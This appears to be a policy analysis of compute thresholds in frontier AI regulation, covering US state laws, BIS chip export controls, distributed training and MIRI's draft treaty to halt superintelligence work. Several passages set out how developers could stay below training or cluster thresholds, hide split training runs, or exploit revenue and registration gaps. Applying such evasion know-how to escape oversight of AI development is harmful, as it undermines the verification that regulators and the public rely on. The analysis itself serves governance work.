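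Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the other two laws. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first in the United States.

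The three laws share their main definitions. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate (2026) used the same wording in its amending bill.

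| Instrument | Line for general models | Money test | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ operations | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | $10^{26}$ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$, including later training | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
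| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing that risk, review it every year, and send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. None of these laws caps training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

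### Regulating companies by their money

These laws use compute to determine which developers are covered and revenue to determine the extent of their obligations. Lawmakers could instead drop the FLOP line and regulate companies above a certain level of revenue or spending.

One reason to place duties on companies is that much of the risk is not tied to any single model. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can come from a model the company never releases, from poor security or from bad management decisions. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware. Duties on a company also continue between models, and a company cannot get below a revenue threshold by choosing a more efficient training method.

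Brundage and colleagues give another reason, which is that a rule based on one use of compute can quickly go out of date. Early rules relied on pre-training compute, but reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models then became more important. They define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, rather than proposing a revenue test. They accept that thresholds based on money or compute are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

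A test based on revenue alone would burden a large retailer with a modest model of its own, but miss a laboratory funded by investors that trained a very capable model and earned almost nothing. The state laws spare the retailer by also requiring a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the laboratory would still owe only the lighter duties.

Spending is closer to the activity regulators care about, and it rises before a model exists. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, HB 3506, defines a developer as anyone who has trained at least one foundation model with computing worth $100 million at cloud prices, and sets no FLOP line. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, covers a model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations or cost more than $100 million. If the price of computing halved, a run of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations would cost about $75 million. SB 3444 would still cover it, because meeting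 either condition is enough, but SB 1047 would not.

Spending also has drawbacks as a measure of a whole company. Accountants would have to separate the cost of research from the cost of serving customers, though both often use the same chips. Yearly spending on training falls to zero in a pause, and a company that has already paid for its chips can restart without much new investment. Revenue is still a reasonable way to decide who can afford an audit.

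### Staying below a training line

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that could give a developer a capable model without crossing a training compute threshold. Developers use all of them for ordinary reasons, mostly to save money. They matter more during a pause, when a developer still has its chips and older models.

The simplest technique is heavy fine-tuning of a model that is below the line. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether the extra compute counted. Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to track every small adjustment, so they looked for the smallest amount of further training that reliably makes a model better. In the scaling law they use, a model's loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.15}$. Loss varies by about 1 per cent for other reasons, so they require an improvement of 2 per cent:

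$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

The developer must therefore add 14.4 per cent to the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos round this up to 15 per cent and propose it as the point at which fine-tuning starts to count. The calculation is sound for average loss but less so for particular skills. They cite a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

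Another technique is to use an existing model as a teacher. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Related methods let a new model learn from a trained one and then surpass it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reuse cuts training compute by up to a factor of ten, and suggest a threshold ten times lower for models made this way.

That factor is probably too high for a developer trying to advance. It is based partly on students having about a tenth of their teachers' parameters, which is not the same as needing a tenth of the training compute. In the plotted comparison of language models, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. One of the related methods reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 15 for matching the old system, but only 2 to 5 for surpassing it.

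A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and training it further. The enlarged model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Published reductions in training compute range from 20 to 76 per cent. The highest figure comes from an image model, and the same method reduced compute by about 60 per cent for a small language model.

The last technique uses more compute during inference, when the model runs. The model might generate many answers and select the best, or reason for longer before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP could then perform like one trained with $10^{26}$. Beyond that point, the gains level off in most areas but continue further in mathematics and coding. Each request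 also becomes far more expensive, which makes the technique unattractive for a service with millions of users, though a developer using a model for its own research has fewer requests to pay for.

California and New York have closed some of these gaps. Their definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the first operation, and its phrase "other material modifications" probably covers enlarging a model. It does not clearly count a teacher's compute towards a distilled student's total. New York's original act counted a student distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the student's compute cost more than $5 million, but the state dropped that clause when it adopted California's definitions. A developer that distils its own secret frontier model is still a frontier developer, because it trained the teacher, but it may not have to publish a report when it releases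 the student.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code for frontier AI, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference compute. The state laws, which the paper did not cover, also count only training compute. They require large developers to manage the risks of using frontier models internally, but that duty depends on how the company trained the model, not on how much compute it uses to run the model.

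Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the training total. A regulator would then need to know how a developer uses its models, which may vary from one request to the next. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and finds that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Most of these controls need the cooperation of whoever owns the computers, and a developer working in secret would not give it. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven of the 20.

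### What the definitions cover during a halt

Executive Order 14110 required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. A company that had stopped training and announced no plans could argue that it was doing neither. The duty to report who held the model's weights applied to the same companies, so it might have lapsed too.

The cluster rule had no such gap, because it applied to anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess" a large enough cluster, whatever they did with it. None of the state definitions contains an equivalent. Under the cluster rule, the government would have learnt where the chips were and how fast they could run, but not what they were used for. A company with 80,000 H100s in each of three separate data centres would have been below the threshold at every site.

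The state laws cover whoever "has trained" a frontier model, with no expiry date, so a developer that crossed the line once remains a frontier developer after it halts, even if it deletes the model. All three laws define catastrophic risk to include risk from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same phrase. The laws therefore cover stored weights. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, and it must keep that framework up to date during the halt.

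But the frontier definitions don't depend on how many chips a company has. A company with 100,000 H100s whose largest model took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is not a frontier developer until it starts a run that it intends to take past $10^{26}$ FLOP. The definitions also apply to the person who did the training, so a new firm that bought a frontier developer's weights and data centres might not qualify until it began a run of its own, though a court could read the definition more broadly.

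The revenue test can release a developer from its heavier duties after it stops training and selling. Suppose a developer with no affiliates earns $2 billion in 2026, then stops both on 1 January 2027. It remains a large frontier developer throughout 2027, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. After a year without income, it stops being one on 1 January 2028, the same day the Illinois audit duty begins for developers that still qualify.

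If the company resumed training in March 2028, it would not need a framework or an audit, and it would not have to report on internal use. Even if it released a new model in September and earned $600 million by the end of December, it would not count as large again until January 2029. In the meantime, it would have the lighter duties, including a transparency report in September.

Few companies could use this route. A developer that halts training but keeps its customers keeps its revenue, and one that belongs to a large group is covered because the group's revenue counts. The revenue test misses an independent company that stops doing business entirely, and one that never had much revenue.

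Even a large developer does not have to tell the state that it has halted or restarted training. Its next transparency report is due when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Its summaries of the risks of internal use might reveal a new model sooner. In California, these summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to any change. In both states, a summary is due only if the developer has assessed those risks. A one-month training run could begin and end between two summaries.

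California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The aim is for "frontier developer" to cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A company that had paused training for two years might no longer fit that description, so an updated definition could exclude it while it still had everything it needed to restart. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A large cluster is easier to verify than the training total of an unreleased model, which is a reason to add clusters to the definition.

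## Limits on chip stocks and cluster size

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers but do not limit how many chips they own. At the federal level, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have rationed exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. Exporters never had to comply with its quotas, but it is still the most detailed official plan for limiting stocks of chips instead of training runs.

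### The Framework's quotas

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, measures chips in total processing performance (TPP). As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, a chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \cdot M \cdot b$$

$M$ is the rate in trillions per second and $b$ is the bit length. The 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate is a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is $989.5 \times 16$, or 15,832. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. Dividing a TPP limit by 15,832 converts it to H100-equivalents.

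The Framework divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners of the United States faced few limits. Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, stayed under the existing restrictions. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double this through an arrangement with the American government, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

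BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed each recipient to import up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted shipments from all sellers to the recipient's ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get more by using several suppliers or subsidiaries. But these orders did not count towards the country's allocation, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* by CSIS, a think tank. Thirty unrelated companies could together have imported 51,000 H100s in a year on top of that allocation.

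The table converts these limits, and a newer one from November 2026, into H100s and training times at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents | Time to $10^{25}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, doubled | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| Country allocation | 790 million | 50,000 | 6 days | 59 days |
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 172 days | 4.7 years |
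| Remote access for companies from embargoed countries (2026) | 12 million | 758 | 386 days | 10.6 years |

Large cloud companies could apply for an authorisation that exempted them from the country allocations. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, authorised companies based in the United States and its closest partners could place at most 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside those countries, and at most 7 per cent in any other single country. These limits were percentages of all the advanced chips a company owned, including idle ones, so the permitted number rose with the company's total. A firm with two million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 in a country whose own allocation was 50,000.

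BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also restricted exports of the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was $10^{26}$ training operations, the same as in Executive Order 14110. The control did not cover weights that anyone could already download.

### Reasons for the numbers

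BIS wanted to keep the most advanced models, and the large clusters that train them, away from hostile users. The preamble cites intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also states an economic aim, that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

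An official notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, justifies the small-order limit on the grounds that the quantities are "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". This is true of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run, which would take 1,700 H100s almost five years, but it holds less well for the EU's $10^{25}$ line, which the same chips could reach in under six months. The limit also renewed every January, so a buyer could have built up about 5,100 H100s in three years.

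BIS justified the country allocations in more general terms. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a three-year roadmap that would give industry predictability while reducing the risks from unchecked proliferation of the most advanced models and largest clusters. The agency left allocations for later years open because security needs and the industry were changing.

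A country with an allocation of 50,000 H100s could still have done frontier training by the standards of early 2025, since those chips in a single cluster could have completed a $10^{26}$ FLOP run in two months. A doubled allocation would almost exactly match the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, though this may be a coincidence. The quotas would mainly have kept each country's computing well below that of the largest American companies.

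### Withdrawal and the controls of late 2026

The Semiconductor Industry Association strongly objected to the rule, telling BIS that it imposed quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products – regardless of use" (SIA, 2025). The association's members sell those products, but its description is accurate because TPP measures only speed.

In May 2025, shortly before exporters were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) reports the agency's reasons, none of which concerns the accuracy of the TPP figures: the rule burdened industry, offended countries in the middle group and "stifled American innovation".

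The formal repeal came only with a new rule, in effect since 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it removed the worldwide licence requirement, the small-order exception and the control on model weights. The main American controls on AI chips are now these:

- **Destination.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to about 45 countries. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt in those five countries if the supplier files reports.
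- **Owner.** Companies based in the embargoed countries, or owned by parents there, need a licence wherever they receive the chips.
- **Remote access.** A licence is required for chips going to any foreign data centre that provides companies from embargoed countries with access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Before this rule, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could apparently rent time on them in Southeast Asia.
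- **Sales to China.** A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It limits shipments of each product to half the number sold for use in the United States.

It is unclear whether BIS can regulate access to computing as well as hardware exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The agency also supported a bill to give it that power, but Congress has not passed it.

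### What these limits register during a halt

A limit on chip stocks applies to all the chips a company holds, however the company uses them. A company with 100,000 H100s would still have 1.58 billion TPP if it moved them all from training to serving customers, or switched them off. A regulator can use this figure to calculate how long a new training run would take, but not how long the company would need to prepare it.

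The Framework would have provided only part of this information. BIS counted exports against the country allocations from 1 January 2025, which left out chips that had arrived earlier. The Framework also set no limit on chips inside the United States, where the leading American developers have most of theirs.

The November 2026 rule counts access to computing, whoever owns the chips. If a Chinese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and stops training, the data centre stays over the limit while it provides access, because the rule is not restricted to training. If the developer ends the lease, the count falls to zero, although the same chips may still be available to rent.

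National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can require a new authorisation if the use of their capacity changes. This is one of the few rules that would apply when a dormant cluster returns to use. But it covers only foreign data centres serving companies from embargoed countries, and BIS would still have to find out about the change.

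Stock limits also restrict harmless uses, because the same chips can train a frontier model, simulate the climate or recommend products in an online shop. The November rule exempts data centres that these companies use only to rank or suggest products and content. This spares ordinary businesses, but an exempt cluster could later be used for training, so the exemption is safe only if someone checks how the chips are used.

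It is difficult to check what a cluster is being used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that power readings can reveal a large cluster but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips might do better, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

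A regulator can count every large cluster, which burdens some harmless users, or exempt harmless uses and rely on what operators report. Registration burdens operators much less than a quota does, so it is easier to justify applying it broadly.

### Who holds the chips

No public register lists AI chips by owner, so estimates of holdings usually start from sales. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s by January 2026. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. If American customers bought 85 per cent of them (1.7 million), the January rule would let China buy half as many, or 850,000. Including a comparable chip from AMD brings the total to nearly 900,000.

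IFP (2026), another think tank, cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Nvidia's reported inventory was 700,000. IFP equates two million H200s with the computing power of about one OpenAI-sized laboratory. This implies that OpenAI had access to roughly two million H100-equivalents, though it may have rented many of them.

The Framework's country allocations were small. An allocation of 50,000 H100s was about 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's estimated computing power a year later. The January 2026 rule could allow China 17 times as many chips as the Framework would have allocated to a country in the middle group.

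The estimates also go out of date quickly. If OpenAI's computing grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, the rate Kumar and Manning assume for the world's AI computing, 50,000 H100s would be about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI's total by January 2027. A fixed limit on chips therefore becomes stricter relative to the leaders each year, unlike a percentage limit such as the one for cloud companies.

### Training across many small sites

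A limit on cluster size works only if frontier training needs large clusters. Developers prefer them because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, and connections within a data centre are thousands of times faster than ordinary internet connections. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results.

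Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asks whether a developer could use such methods to train a large model at sites too small to require registration. Rahman works at MIRI and tests the limit in its draft treaty, which would require registration of any cluster faster than 16 H100s. He assumes a well-funded developer, consumer-grade internet connections and an authority actively searching for hidden training. His simulation covers only pre-training, the stage that needs the most communication.

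He allows up to two years for a run. A very long run is not worthwhile if a rival can start later with better chips, better algorithms and more money, and still finish first. The longest worthwhile run is

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

where the terms in the denominator are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At today's rates, $T$ is about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow growth to 6 per cent a year for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for investment, which makes $T$ about 740 days. By slowing progress, a pause would make long, slow secret runs more worthwhile.

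The next table gives his results for three thresholds. The last column compares each threshold with the largest published run of this kind, which used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

| Threshold | Cost of hardware | Small sites | Centralised training for an equally good model | Threshold relative to largest published run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ (MIRI draft) | $1.6 million | 2 | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 2 times |
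| $10^{25}$ (EU) | $31 million | 34 | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 21 times |
| $10^{26}$ (California) | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 208 times |

The result for $10^{24}$ FLOP is fairly convincing, because that amount is only about twice what developers have already demonstrated. The result for $10^{26}$ FLOP is much less certain. Rahman bases the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolates to up to 250 times that number. He considers the basic finding robust but the figures above $10^{26}$ FLOP substantially uncertain. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data and that all sites finish each round on time.

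Distributed training also lowers model quality. A model can't easily be larger than one site's memory can hold, so the developer ends up training a small model on far more data than is efficient. By Rahman's own measure, the $10^{26}$ FLOP run would produce a model about as good as one trained centrally with $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is roughly GPT-4's estimated training compute and about a third of GPT-5's. These figures therefore don't support his claim that distributed training can match current frontier models, although later fine-tuning could improve the model.

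Splitting a run among small sites would not exempt a developer from the EU or California rules, which apply wherever the training happens. It would make the run easier to hide, but these rules already depend on what developers report, and a company that wants to sell its model has to reveal that it exists. Splitting is a greater problem for a treaty that bans large runs, because a violator would have a strong reason to keep the model secret.

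### Registering memory as well as speed

Rahman recommends that clusters register if they exceed 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Limits such as MIRI's and the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 count only speed. Fifty A100s, an older type of chip, are slightly slower than 16 H100s but can have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 1,280. They could therefore hold a much larger model without having to register under a speed-only limit of 16 H100s.

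A second limit of 1,280 gigabytes would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Rahman estimates that a violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a secret $10^{25}$ FLOP run would cost about 50 per cent more. A well-funded developer could still afford this, but more sites mean more purchases, more buildings and more staff who might report the project.

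He expects little burden on legitimate users because registration would usually begin at about 17 specialised chips. That figure is right for H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but some versions of Nvidia's GH200 have 144 gigabytes, so nine of them would exceed the limit. As manufacturers add memory to new chips, the limit would cover smaller groups of chips unless regulators raised it.

The November 2026 rule deals with split clusters another way, by adding together the computing at "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads even if their only connection is digital. Executive Order 14110 counted each data centre separately. But under the new definition, separate sites might not count as linked until they begin working together, so a dormant network could stay below the limit until it restarted. Adding up everything under one parent company, as the Framework did for small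 orders, would avoid this problem.

Besides the memory limit, Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. He rejects limits on internet speed as too burdensome and traffic monitoring as ineffective. He rates the registry as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. He rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but gives them a low rating against states, because an outside authority cannot easily reach insiders in a foreign state's project. He rates the memory limit and inspections as moderately effective against both.

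Many of the chips already in use cannot be retrofitted with location checks, so a registry would have to rely on sales records and inspections for those. These methods can also find chips that haven't been switched on, whereas monitoring power or internet traffic works only once the machines are running.

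## The MIRI draft treaty: a ban above 10^24 FLOP

The treaty limit that Rahman tested comes from a complete draft that his colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text of 15 articles and the reasoning behind each. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet. Unlike the American and European laws, their draft deals directly with developers that have stopped training and kept their chips.

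### The limits

The draft contains four main numbers, which the authors call best guesses:

- New training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal.
- Post-training runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP would be illegal. This limit is mainly for models that exist before the agreement takes effect, and any further training of those models counts as post-training.
- Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list.
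- Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Chips form a group if they share a site, work together over a network, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second.

MIRI estimates that a run at the $10^{24}$ cap costs about a million dollars, so a run at $10^{22}$ would cost about ten thousand dollars. The small language model in the European Commission's worked example, at $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, would need both signatures.

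An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body would run it. The head of that body could change the compute thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

### Why the cap is so low

Nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous system needs, and MIRI argues that scaling laws do not settle the question. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its compute, but forecasters would still need to know what level of loss corresponds to a capability such as doing research independently. Benchmark scores could provide that link if the benchmarks matched real work. Scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks forecasts might become possible once a halt had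 stopped that improvement. The threshold would then be easier to justify after the treaty had been in force for a while, but negotiators have to choose it beforehand.

MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble, and they depend on two assumptions. The first is that $10^{24}$ FLOP, the cap, is too little to produce superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty takes effect. The second is that $10^{22}$ FLOP, the monitoring threshold below which nobody would inspect runs, is too little even with better algorithms developed illegally.

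Current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. When MIRI wrote, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. There was also anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development, and OpenAI had announced a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI is particularly worried about automated research because widespread access to it would make a ban on research harder to verify.

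Algorithms will also improve before any treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagines would take one to two years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a $10^{24}$ FLOP run two years later would be equivalent to a $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP run with the original methods. That is nearly twice the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The cap is slightly below the training compute of near-frontier models from that year, but by the time it applied, developers could probably build better models than those without exceeding it.

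Compliance is easier to check with a higher threshold, because a $10^{26}$ FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a $10^{24}$ FLOP run on 1,000. MIRI gave ease of checking little weight, and admits that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably. It did want to avoid catching hobbyists by accident, and 16 H100s would need about a week to reach even $10^{22}$ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the 16-chip limit and says that the thresholds should exclude most household and personal use.

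### The 730-day figure

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because so small a cluster would need 730 days to reach the cap. With 16-bit arithmetic that is possible only at peak speed, but Scher and colleagues base the figure on 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast, and on 50 per cent utilisation:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 731\ \text{days}$$

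The doubled speed and the halved utilisation cancel out, so the result is the same as for 16-bit arithmetic at peak speed. The paper calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take two and a half years, even with 8-bit arithmetic. A treaty should use the optimistic figure because it is closer to the shortest time a violator would need.

Newer hardware could shorten that time. The cap counts every low-precision operation in full, but the cluster limit weights a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. A cluster within the limit would therefore need only about a year if its chips could train with 4-bit numbers.

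The 730-day figure also applies only to training a new model. The cap on post-training is a tenth as high, so the same 16 chips would reach it in 73 days. The shorter figure is more relevant to a developer that has stopped training, because it already has models to improve.

The draft's definition of a cluster also includes the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit that Rahman recommends, but the appendix on locating chips still mentions only computing capacity.

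### Gathering the chips

The draft treaty would guard against breakout mainly by gathering chips in places where other countries can watch and, if necessary, disable them. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country would have to locate every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared facility if it was not already in one, and submit a register of its chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

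Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger centre and use them remotely. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction, so a country could not hide a stockpile by declaring it scrap.

An appendix estimates how soon authorities could register clusters of each size. The table compares these estimates with the time each cluster would need to reach the cap, using the same assumptions as the 730-day figure.

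| Cluster size | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

For the cluster sizes listed in the schedule, except the largest, the authorities would complete registration by about the time a run started on the first day could reach the cap. The schedule works less well for sizes in between. A cluster of 900 H100s could reach the cap in 13 days, but the authorities might not register it until day 100, which would leave time for seven such runs. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text. The text allows 120 days for all clusters above 16 H100s, but the appendix expects the search for the smallest to take two years.

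Other articles restrict what countries can do with chips and how many they can make. Inspectors would check that declared chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work. One method would be to connect the chips with slow cables, because training sends much more data between chips than running a model does. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Neither the AI Act nor the state laws include such a check on idle hardware.

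The Executive Council could also limit yearly chip production, to prevent any country from building up a stock that would shorten its breakout time if it left the agreement. Members could trade chips fairly freely but would need the Council's consent to transfer chip-making machines. Chips usually last only a few years, while a country that acquired a factory and then left could produce chips for much longer.

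### Restricting research

Without limits on research, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would let one H100 do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

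The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training outside monitored facilities, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

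MIRI thinks this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total, and it cites the head of Amazon's AGI lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Small numbers make researchers easier to track, but a government that wanted to resume frontier training would also need to recruit very few of them. MIRI concedes that a small group working on a new kind of AI with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

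### What stays dormant

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. The draft allows people to keep using these models and to post-train them within the limits. Scher and colleagues allow this partly because developers have released the weights of many of the models and nobody can recall them, and partly because they want the world to keep the benefits of existing AI.

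The draft treaty would leave in use every model released before it took effect, which becomes riskier the longer an agreement takes. MIRI judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research just by running. But much more capable models could be released before the treaty took effect. If some of those could do AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what models were used for as well as what chips were training, and MIRI does not know how difficult that would be.

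The $10^{23}$ FLOP limit on post-training would stop some improvements but not others. The reinforcement learning that trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason took roughly $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, eight times the limit. The late training stage that improved Tülu 405B took about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, so a developer could repeat a stage of that size 20 times before reaching the monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$. The draft applies its limits to each run and does not specify whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it is not, a dozen runs just below $10^{22}$ FLOP would bring the total above $10^{23}$ without anyone's approval.

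A developer could therefore comply and still keep its chips in working order, continue using its best models, and store its training code and data. No article requires it to destroy any of these. Its researchers would have other work, though inspectors would know where they were.

The authors recognise that this could make breakout too quick. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, but they give no estimate for a violator that still has its chips. Their treaty leaves the chips intact because they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce it, would be enough.

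How long other countries would have to respond depends on the site. Under the paper's assumptions, 100,000 H100s in a declared facility could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in 12 days. Inspectors there would notice immediately if the operator expelled them and started a run, so other countries would have days to act. The draft allows sanctions, cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes.

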